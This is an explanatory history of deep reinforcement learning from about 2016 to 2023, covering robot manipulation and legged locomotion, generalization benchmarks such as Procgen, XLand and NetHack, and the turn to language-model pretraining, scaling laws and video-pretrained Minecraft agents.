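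In its best result, the hand solved the hardest scramble in two of ten attempts. It completed at least half of the solution in six of ten, which corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. Most scrambles fall between these two in difficulty. Even the camera-only version used a cube with a corner cut out of each centre sticker, and a motion-capture system still tracked the fingertips.

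Small error rates compound over long tasks. If every action were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 actions would mean a success rate of about 96% per action. The hand would need about 99.8% per action to complete such a scramble nine times out of ten.

The policy's ability to adapt was more impressive than its success rate. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they did not measure how much its performance dropped. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. So it was learning about its surroundings during an episode without changing its weights. This was some progress on the adaptation problem Sutskever had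 listed in 2017, but only for the physical properties of one hand and one object.

The project also showed how closely a robot policy depends on its equipment. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 block policy on their updated hand, its median fell from 13 to 2. They thought the drop was due to changes they had since made to the hand and the simulation. A new policy trained with automatic domain randomization reached a median of 42 on the same task. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still used the technique to turn cubes.

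### Practice on physical robots

At Google, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins without using a simulator. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. Over four months, the arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours.

QT-Opt's network takes a camera image and a possible movement and estimates the reward that will follow, roughly the chance that the grasp will succeed. To choose a movement, the program scores 64 random candidates, keeps the best six, draws 64 more that resemble them and takes the best of those. Because the network can evaluate any movement, it can learn from attempts that earlier policies made, which is useful when data takes months to collect.

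The reward was 1 if the arm ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, less a small penalty for each step. To check, the arm dropped whatever it was holding and the program compared camera images from before and after. The dropped object landed back in the bin, ready for another attempt, though people still had to change the objects every four hours during the working day. Random movements would rarely have picked anything up, so the arms began with a simple hand-written routine that succeeded 15–30% of the time.

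Trained only on the stored attempts, the network picked up objects it had never seen 87% of the time. After another 28,000 grasps with the newest policy, it succeeded in 96% of about 700 attempts, compared with 78% for Google's earlier method. It had learned to knock over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip and to follow a ball that rolled away. In a harder test, an arm had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, and 76% of the attempts succeeded. The last few objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner.

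QT-Opt is good evidence that deep RL could work on physical robots with a sparse reward and generalize to new objects. But it had learned only one skill, and half a million attempts for each further skill would be impractical. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) called the prospect of training a generalist robot this way "daunting". They tried to reduce the number of attempts needed per skill by training one network on 12 tasks, again with seven robots. The tasks included lifting any object, lifting a particular piece of plastic food and placing food on a divided plate.

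Each task needed its own reward. People labelled about 5,000 images per task to train a second network, which classified each attempt as a success or failure from the final camera image. The program could then use one attempt for several tasks. If the robot reached for a carrot but lifted a sausage, the attempt counted as a failure at lifting carrots and a success at lifting sausages.

MT-Opt succeeded 89% of the time at lifting any object, 58% on average over the 12 tasks and 29% on the worst. Its single network, trained on all 12 tasks, succeeded 39% of the time at lifting sausages, compared with 3% for a network trained only on that task with the same successful examples. Learning all 12 tasks instead of only two also raised the success rate at placing an object on the plate from 63% to 85%.

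The researchers then added two new tasks, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it. With less than a day of practice, the extended network reached 70% and 44%. A network trained only on the new tasks reached 33% and 5%. With more practice, the extended network reached 92% and 79%.

These results are better evidence of transfer than anything from OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. The range of tasks was still narrow, because the new tasks used the same arms and the same kind of bin. People also had to decide which tasks were similar enough to share attempts. When Kalashnikov and colleagues shared every attempt among all the tasks, average success fell from 58% to 35%. The network received its task as an entry on a fixed list, so people couldn't ask for a new task in words, as they later could with robots guided by language models.

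### OpenAI closes its robotics team

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on both robot-hand papers, said on a podcast in July 2021 that the company had disbanded its robotics team (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). According to a company statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), OpenAI made the decision in October 2020, a year after the Rubik's cube result.

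Zaremba's main reason for disbanding the team was a lack of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could make "gigantic progress" wherever it had access to data, and that the lack of it "was holding us back in terms of robotics". He found the decision hard but thought it best for the company. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did OpenAI Disband Its Robotics Team?* gives another reason, that pretraining had come to look more effective than working within the limits of robotics data. OpenAI was not giving up reinforcement learning, and its statement mentioned RL with human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward, as a faster way to make progress in the field.

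Data was still scarce after 13,000 years of simulated practice, because all of that practice involved one hand and one cube. For another object, the team would have had to build and randomize another model, so more computing power could add practice with the cube but not the variety of objects in a kitchen.

Zaremba's explanation is good evidence of where OpenAI expected the fastest progress in 2020. It does not show that the robotics work had reached a dead end, and the company later returned to robotics. Wodecki (2024) reported in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* that OpenAI was hiring engineers to train language models that also handle inputs such as images, for use in its partners' robots.

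### Walking over rough ground

Outside games, training in simulation had its clearest success with legged robots. When Irpan wrote his critique in early 2018, Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of such robots, mostly used classical control methods, which calculate movements from equations of physics. Researchers at ETH Zurich were working with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog.

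Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal entirely in simulation. The controller used no cameras, only sensors for the robot's joints, orientation and acceleration. The simulated ground was always rigid, with hills, steps and stairs. With the same controller, unadjusted, the physical robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. The controller also ran on two robots in four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition in exploring underground spaces, and never failed. The team's earlier controller, built with classical methods, had often failed on loose branches and mud.

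When Lee and colleagues trained the sensor-only policy directly with ordinary RL, it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time. They therefore used RL to train a "teacher" policy, which received information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape of the ground around each foot and the friction under it. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher's actions, using only a record of recent readings from the robot's own sensors. If a foot stops sooner than expected, for instance, that record indicates that the foot has hit a step. The student learned to lift a trapped foot higher, although nobody had programmed this reflex.

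The training program also kept choosing terrain that the robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. This kept the difficulty close to the robot's ability, as an evenly matched opponent does for a Go player. The engineers supplied a basic stepping rhythm, which the policy adjusted.

The controller sensed the ground only by touch, so it was slow and could not detect a cliff before stepping off it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added sensors that map the height of the ground ahead. Such maps are often wrong, because tall grass looks solid and snow can leave gaps in the map. They added noise and gaps to the simulated maps, and the student controller learned to rely on touch when the map was unreliable.

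The new controller walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the old one, and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, where the old one began to struggle at 20 cm. ANYmal completed a 2.2 km hike on a Swiss mountain in 78 minutes, compared with a suggested time of 76 minutes for people, and stopped only to have a loose shoe fixed and its batteries changed. Miki and colleagues recorded no falls in their outdoor tests. The approach has continued to improve, and the robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reached peak speeds of 6 metres per second.

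### Why walking was easier than handling objects

A walking robot mainly needs an accurate simulation of its own body, which stays the same wherever it goes. The ground varies widely, but it disturbs the robot in only a few ways: a foot lands early, lands late, sinks or slips. Training on many shapes of hard ground exposed ANYmal to enough of these disturbances to prepare it for mud. A robot hand also needs an accurate simulation of the object it holds, and objects differ in more ways. OpenAI's simulated Rubik's cube, for example, had 26 separate pieces.

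Walking also requires less sensing. ANYmal could measure most of what it needed through its joints. The hand worked inside a cage of cameras, which had to track an object partly hidden by the fingers. The hand also had touch sensors, but OpenAI did not use them because their readings were too hard to simulate.

Legged robots can also correct mistakes more easily, since a robot that slips can usually recover with its next step, while a hand that drops a cube has failed. Walking can use the same reward on any terrain, because progress in the requested direction is a good measure everywhere and is available at every moment. Each handling task has its own definition of success, so MT-Opt needed thousands of labelled images for every task.

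Walking is useful in many places, but it is a single skill, and a household robot would need hundreds of others. ANYmal's controller also depended on a person or a navigation program to give it a direction, and then worked out where to put the robot's feet.

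## Agents in unfamiliar and open environments, 2016 to 2022

A general agent would have to handle tasks outside its training, which neither OpenAI's robot hand nor ANYmal could do. OpenAI took up this problem in December 2016, ten months before AlphaGo Zero. Over the next six years, several groups built environments to train such agents or to measure how well an agent handled unfamiliar tasks.

### Universe and World of Bits

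OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced a platform that turned existing games, websites and other programs into training environments. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms, which researchers could then apply to robotics and language. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that environments and computation had replaced fixed datasets as AI's "new strategic battleground". OpenAI closed its robotics team four years later for lack of data.

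The agent saw the same screen as a person and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. It needed no access to a program's code, so one agent could in principle use anything that runs on a computer. The first release had about 1,000 environments, most of them Flash games, which are small games played in web browsers. Only a few hundred environments supplied a reward. Each Flash game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained another network to read the score off the screen.

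In *Pong*, an agent scored +17 out of a possible 21 after an hour of training. People scored −11, but the game ran at four times the normal speed. RL also worked on several racing games. The agent could not find the reward by exploring on some browser tasks, which OpenAI solved by training it to imitate recordings of people.

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described the browser part of the project. Its 80 small practice tasks ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. Real websites were harder to use because they change from day to day and give no reward. The researchers paid people online to write questions that a website could answer and demonstrate how to find the answers. They also stored the websites' traffic so that agents could practise on a fixed copy without, for instance, booking real flights. The agents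 learned to complete a range of these tasks through both imitation and RL.

Random exploration soon becomes impractical on web tasks. If a form requires a five-letter name, an agent that presses letter keys at random types it correctly about once in 12 million tries, and it has to click on the right box first.

OpenAI replaced Universe in April 2018. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) explains that the team could not get good results because the environments did not wait for the agent, ran only in real time and often misread the game's state from the screen. An agent therefore could not take "thinking breaks", as the documentation for *Universe* put it, and its developers could not speed up training as they could in a simulator. When the score was misread, the agent received the wrong reward.

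Karpathy, who had worked on the web agents, gave a more basic reason in October 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the project had been "way too early". He said that an agent that types and clicks at random earns rewards too rarely to learn from them, and that it first needs what a language model learns in pretraining. He was speaking with hindsight, and his explanation is compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI's next platform, Gym Retro, fixed the engineering problems, so its results help show how much those problems had mattered.

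### New levels of Sonic

Gym Retro runs old console games in an emulator. The emulator pauses until the agent acts, can run faster than real time and reads the score directly from the game's memory. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used it to test whether practice on some levels of a game helps an agent learn others.

The 2018 paper "Gotta Learn Fast" used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. Agents could practise on 47 of them without a time limit, then had a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, to learn each of the other 11. Most of these test levels had familiar scenery and objects in a new layout. An agent earned up to 9,000 points for the distance it covered and up to 1,000 for finishing quickly.

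| Player | Practice on other levels | Average score on test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 |
| JERK, a simple hand-written program | None | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | 47 levels | 2,969 |
| PPO | 47 levels | 3,128 |
| People | 2 hours | 7,438 |

Practice on the 47 levels doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned did transfer, but it scored only 14% higher than Rainbow without that practice. JERK, which doesn't use the screen, beat PPO without practice. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when stuck and repeats the action sequences that have scored best. Given an hour on each test level, people scored more than twice as much as the best agent.

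OpenAI then held a public contest, and its final test used 11 new levels made by experienced level designers. Of the 923 teams that registered, 229 submitted agents. The best agent scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000. OpenAI reported that this agent and the one in third place had first been trained on other Sonic levels. The agent in second place, with 4,446, had learned each level from scratch. Its developers had tried training it on other levels first and found that this made its results worse.

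Better engineering was therefore not enough to produce much transfer. The contest was a weak test of Karpathy's explanation, however, because Sonic rewards nearly every step to the right. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which extended the platform to over 1,000 games, is more relevant. Existing algorithms did very well in games that give points often and mainly require fast reactions, but struggled when rewards were sparse or when the player had to plan more than a few seconds ahead. OpenAI thought mastering the whole collection would probably require new techniques.

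### How many levels an agent needs

Forty-seven levels may have been too few. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to find out how many would be enough. The player runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, and a program can generate any number of levels. The researchers gave each agent the same amount of practice but varied the number of training levels, then tested the agents on unseen levels. The table gives the results for the better of two types of network.

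| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new level every time | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels played them almost perfectly but failed on a third of new ones. Closing most of that gap took several thousand training levels. The number needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still 24 percentage points with 1,000 training mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

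*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks generalized better. Beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers think this happens because a large set includes levels of every difficulty, and what an agent learns on the easier ones helps it with the harder ones.

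In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels of each game in a fixed order, as in an Atari game. The agents got through the first several levels of most games and seemed to be learning to play. When the levels were put in random order, the same agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. High scores on Atari may therefore partly reflect memory of particular situations, since agents there also see nearly the same screens over and over.

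Agents trained on enough variety could match people on new levels. In the Obstacle Tower Challenge, agents climbed a randomly generated 3D tower, avoiding obstacles and solving puzzles. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* reports that the best agent averaged 19.4 floors in towers it had not seen, about as many as experienced players. People who had never played video games averaged 15. Alex Nichol, who had worked on the Sonic benchmark, built the winning agent.

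Similarly, OpenAI's robot hand worked better in the real world after training in more varied simulations. But each Procgen agent learned only one of the 16 games, and the new levels used to test it came from the same generator as its training levels.

### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Training on more levels does not help an agent that never finds a reward in any of them. Researchers studied this problem with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of actions apart. Ordinary deep RL agents scored at most 2,500 points, even with up to 22 billion frames of play.

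In October 2018, six months after Altman expected OpenAI to beat the game "shortly", *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) presented an agent that passed the average human score. Like Agent57 later, the agent received a novelty bonus. One network, whose random weights never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. Its predictions are accurate for screens it has often seen and poor for new ones, so the size of the error measures novelty. The agent used no human demonstrations and had no access to the game's internal state, but it only occasionally finished the first level.

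*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggested that novelty bonuses fail in two ways. First, an agent that has explored half of one maze may wander into another. By the time it has finished there, it has used up the bonuses along the way back to the first maze, so nothing draws it to the unexplored half. Second, even when an agent heads for a promising place, the random actions it takes to explore may kill it on the way.

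Go-Explore therefore keeps a list of places and returns to them directly:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades. Screens that look identical at this size count as the same place.
2. It saves every new place, together with the actions that led there.
3. It picks a saved place, usually one that it has seldom visited or that recently led to something new, and restores the emulator to that exact moment.
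4. It takes random actions from there, saves any new places or better routes that it finds, and repeats the process.

The routes work only if the game responds exactly the same way every time. In a second phase, the program trains a neural network to imitate the best routes while the game varies slightly at random. The finished network plays from the screen, without restoring anything.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. Its average rose to 666,474 with hand-written code that identified the character's position, the room, the level and the keys the character was carrying. The best run scored over 18 million, more than ten times the human world record. In *Pitfall*, which has 32 treasures scattered over 255 rooms, no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without human demonstrations or a perfectly predictable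 test. Go-Explore averaged 59,494 in that game with the hand-written code.

These enormous improvements depend on a program that the agent can rewind. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that rewinding is legitimate during training as long as the final test is unpredictable, and pointed out that many robots also train in simulators. But an agent working outside a simulator cannot rewind after it sends an email or drops a plate.

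Rewinding the game later proved unnecessary for Atari. A follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), included a version of the algorithm that learns to return to saved places by playing, and Agent57 passed the human benchmark on *Montezuma's Revenge* using exploration bonuses, without rewinding.

### NetHack and Minecraft

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that displays its world in text characters, combines the difficulties of Procgen and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It generates a new dungeon for every game, and a good player has to plan over thousands of turns. In the NetHack Challenge of 2021, entrants could submit either trained neural networks or "symbolic" programs with hand-written rules. The symbolic programs won, and the best of them had more than four times the median score of the best neural entries, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023).

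*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) attributes the result largely to strategy. Programmers could write a routine such as "Find Minetown" (a settlement with shops and a temple) and specify when to use it. A network had to discover such long-range behaviour with many possible actions and sparse rewards. Programmers could also look up the strength of each piece of armour and the abilities of each monster in the game's online encyclopedia, but nobody knew a good way to give that information to an RL agent.

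NetHack can generate a practically unlimited number of different dungeons, so lack of variety does not explain why the networks lost. Variety keeps an agent from memorising its training levels, but the agent still has to find a good strategy.

Piterbarg and colleagues later tried to teach networks the winning program's strategies by recording many of its games, noting which strategy it was following at each moment, and training networks to imitate it. Their best network beat the median score of earlier networks by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise with RL. It remained well behind the hand-written program, and the researchers found that larger networks and more data would not be enough to catch up.

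Minecraft presented a similar problem. Its players explore a large world made of blocks, which they can dig up and turn into tools. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) asked contestants to build an agent that could obtain a diamond. Starting with nothing, the agent has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground.

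The organisers of the 2019 MineRL competition limited how much an agent could practise but supplied over 60 million recorded moments of human play. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond, even with these recordings. The organisers set the same task the next year, and *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) names sparse rewards and the long sequence of steps as the main difficulties.

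Because the contest limited practice, it is evidence that the methods learned slowly, but not that they could never succeed. In 2022 OpenAI made agents that could craft diamond tools after pretraining on video of human players. In 2023 the agent DreamerV3 collected diamonds without any human data. It learned a model of its environment, as MuZero did, and received a reward for each new item on the way to the diamond.

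### XLand

DeepMind's XLand gave the optimists their strongest evidence. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the worlds and the games. A world might contain ramps, platforms and coloured objects. A game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a yellow ball, putting a cube near a pyramid or staying out of an opponent's sight. The program can combine these relations to produce cooperative games, competitive games and mixtures of the two.

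The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so the same network can attempt a game it has never played. Neither AlphaZero nor the Procgen agents could do this.

The training program also chose the tasks. It tested each proposed task on the current agent and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, much as ANYmal's trainers had done with terrain. DeepMind trained five generations of agents in succession. Each generation after the first began by learning to imitate the best agent of the previous one, then improved on it through RL. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds over 200 billion steps of experience, according to DeepMind.

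DeepMind judged the agents by their lowest scores on held-out tasks as well as their typical ones, because an average can hide complete failure on some tasks. The final agents earned some reward on almost all the generated test tasks, and the few on which they failed completely were impossible for people too. The agents had learned without human demonstrations, and they could also take part in games that people had designed for the test, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

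Earning some reward is a fairly low standard. In an unfamiliar game, XLand's agents often did not seem to know what to do, and moved objects around until they reached a state that satisfied the goal. But their earlier training also helped them learn new tasks faster. On several difficult ones, about 30 minutes of further training improved them considerably, while agents that started from random weights learned nothing in that time.

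DeepMind's next agent, AdA, got better at a new task while attempting it, without any change to its weights. It had a memory of its earlier attempts, and its training rewarded it for using them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed, held-out tasks. Both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as quickly as people on most of the tasks. In a larger set of tasks, more attempts raised its score on more than 80% of them. Within its simulated world, AdA had the ability to adapt that Sutskever had found missing in 2017.

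In XLand and AdA, as in the earlier experiments, more varied training enabled agents to handle more new situations, but only within the family of tasks that a designer had built. CoinRun agents learned to play new levels of CoinRun. XLand's agents learned to play new games with the same physics, kinds of objects and list of relations, but they could not have followed an instruction in English or filled in a form on a website.

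The main objection to expanding the family until it includes the tasks people care about is the amount of work required. A physical robot that took ten actions per second would need over 600 years to gather 200 billion steps of experience, so nearly all the training would have to happen in simulation. XLand's program could create a new game instantly by recombining a few relations, and the simulator could check automatically whether a player had reached the goal. To do the same for kitchens or offices, people would have to simulate food, tools, software and other people's reactions, and write a test of success for each kind of task.

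As with OpenAI's robot hand, cheaper computing would not reduce the work of designing the tasks. Universe had tried to avoid that work by using existing programs, but most came without a reward, and agents starting from scratch could not explore the harder ones well enough to find a reward.

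## Progress moves to language-model pretraining, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, language-model pretraining overtook learning from scratch as the main route to general agents. A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting what comes next. Text on the web includes recipes, proofs, computer programs and instructions, so it covers an enormous range of tasks that nobody had to design for training. RL remained useful, mostly as a later and much smaller stage of training.

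### What predicting text teaches

To train a language model, developers split text into tokens. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that follows. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,000 gives a loss of about ten bits. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

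Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) how predicting text can teach a network about the world. An untrained network needs 8 bits to encode each character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. The network then learns which words go together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense.

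Further gains are small and require more knowledge. Suppose a text says that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that cannot match names to pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its prediction error, or less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the sentence. Mistakes like expecting ice cream in a freezer to melt are even rarer. People predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen argued that a model could match them only by learning the facts and reasoning that people use.

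A network can also lower its loss by memorising. But web text contains far more sums than a network can store, so a network that has learned to add will eventually predict them better than one that has memorised examples. Branwen admitted that he had never found this argument fully convincing, because it doesn't include an estimate of how much text or computing power the process needs, and the process might have needed more text than exists.

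Where pretraining works, it avoids the main difficulties of reinforcement learning from scratch. An agent that learns only whether it won gets at most one bit of information per episode, while a language model gets feedback on every token it predicts. The text already contains the correct next token, so training needs no simulator and doesn't depend on finding good actions by chance. It also doesn't need a separate reward for each task, because the same text includes translations, arithmetic, arguments and computer code.

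Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had made a similar point about information in 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry on top. Supervised learning uses examples that come with the right answers, usually from people, and unsupervised learning uses data without those answers. He reasoned that a reward supplies a few bits now and then, while predicting the missing parts of the data supplies millions. AlphaGo Zero, which looked like a counterexample a year later, did not depend on rewards alone, because its search gave it a target for every move.

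### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of its GPT models, in June 2018. It pretrained the model, which had about 117 million weights, on several thousand books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. It learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and it could do some tasks, such as answering simple questions, without further training.

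John Schulman, who co-led OpenAI's reinforcement learning group, said on the podcast Manifold in 2019 that this had surprised him and most other people who saw it. He thought a network that predicts everything wastes some of its capacity on details that do not matter, but that a big enough network can absorb the useful information as well.

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Users could put a few examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. According to Branwen, it could also do arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and write mostly working code, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

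GPT-3 had some ability to transfer knowledge between tasks, which Sutskever had found missing in 2017. This ability was limited to text and came from a larger network and more data. GPT-3 was not an agent, however. Irpan pointed out that it had no notion of intent, could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and often needed carefully worded prompts.

### A formula for the loss

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power grow. Branwen quotes the formula that OpenAI fitted for GPT-3:

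L = 2.57 / C^0.048

Here C is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days, and L is the average loss per token, this time with natural logarithms. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of about 18% would have the same loss. Using ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 10%. Using a thousand times as much as GPT-3 would lower it to 1.24, equivalent to a probability of about 29%.

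These gains are slow, but they are predictable, unlike the results of deep RL, so OpenAI could use small language models to estimate whether a large one would be worth its cost. The formula predicts only the loss, though, and Branwen knew of nobody who could say which new abilities would come with a loss of 1.24.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a model with ten times as many weights needs about 5.5 times as much text. DeepMind revised this estimate in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, finding that developers with more computing power should increase weights and text in equal proportion. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

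### Irpan, Branwen and Jang

Irpan, who had written in 2018 that deep RL did not work yet, published new forecasts for AGI in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* in August 2020. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

| Chance of AGI | Irpan's date in 2015 | Irpan's date in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
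| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Deep RL had improved a little faster than Irpan expected, while transfer between tasks had improved more slowly. Unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected, and GPT-3 had learned from unlabelled web text. This mattered to him because he had expected a shortage of labelled data to hold AI back. Labelling ten times as much data takes ten times as many people, which is not true of making a model ten times larger. He saw the same problem in RL, where people have to define the reward and check that the agent is not exploiting it.

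Irpan also thought he had underestimated computing power and research tools. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from computing and half from better algorithms, and he now put the split at 65% computing and 35% algorithms. He imagined how AGI might arrive soon, with large models learning from text, images and sound together, until "it quickly becomes unthinkable to train anything from scratch". He considered this scenario unlikely, partly because unsupervised learning might work much worse outside language. He said the exact dates came from a gut feeling.

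Branwen went further and argued for a strong scaling hypothesis, that larger networks of a suitable design, trained on more varied data, will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour without many new ideas. He thought OpenAI's leaders believed this but DeepMind's did not. He thought DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, finding the right algorithm for memory, exploration and so on, and he saw Agent57's many components as a product of that approach.

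By then the hypothesis had some evidence from RL too, since agents trained on thousands of CoinRun levels had learned to play new ones. But it didn't explain where an agent's varied data would come from. Eric Jang, then working on robots at Google, addressed this in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). He argued that RL is a poor way to absorb varied data because it has to keep measuring how well the current policy does. For one task with a success rate near 50%, measuring the rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 attempts. A general-purpose robot might face millions of tasks, and its success rates would have to be measured again after every policy update.

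Jang proposed training a network by supervised learning on recorded behaviour, including that of poor policies, with a description attached to each recording. The description could be the reward the agent went on to earn, or a sentence such as "pick up the apple". Developers would then ask the trained network for a high reward, or for a task that no recording showed, and rely on it to generalize. Hindsight Experience Replay had used a similar trick, treating each miss as a success at reaching a different place.

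He called his own estimate of RL's extra cost "hand-wavy". His proposal also depends on recordings that come close enough to the desired behaviour. Networks trained to imitate the hand-written NetHack program, for example, never performed as well as it did.

### Minecraft with and without pretraining

OpenAI's Minecraft agent gave the most direct comparison between pretraining and learning from scratch. The agent, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), used the same mouse and keyboard controls as people. To get a single log with these controls, an agent facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses the button with probability one half at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

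The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while a program logged their actions, and trained a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy after training on 1,962 hours of play, and the researchers found that about 100 hours would have been enough. They used it to label the actions in 70,000 hours of online video.

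A second network then learned to predict the player's next action from the frames so far, much as a language model predicts the next token. Without any reward, it learned to chop trees, swim, hunt animals and occasionally build a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It built 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for people.

The researchers then used RL to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way.

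| Starting point for RL | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Pretrained on video | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but could not smelt iron |
| Pretrained, then trained further on videos of the early game | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

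People with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%. Baker and colleagues say the agent needs the penalty to keep it from forgetting skills. While RL improves its tree-chopping, which earns rewards early, the agent can lose skills it learned from the videos but has not yet had a chance to use. AlphaStar's training had included a similar penalty.

RL contributed a great deal here, since the pretrained network never got beyond crafting tables without it. But RL could reinforce only behavior that the agent already produced sometimes, and the network trained without the early-game videos probably smelted iron too rarely for that.

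DreamerV3, the agent that found diamonds without human data, came from DeepMind and the University of Toronto. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained its model to reconstruct the screen as well as predict rewards. They trained the policy on sequences of about 15 steps generated by this model. The agent found at least one diamond in each of ten training runs.

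| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of video, plus recorded play | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with single actions for crafting |
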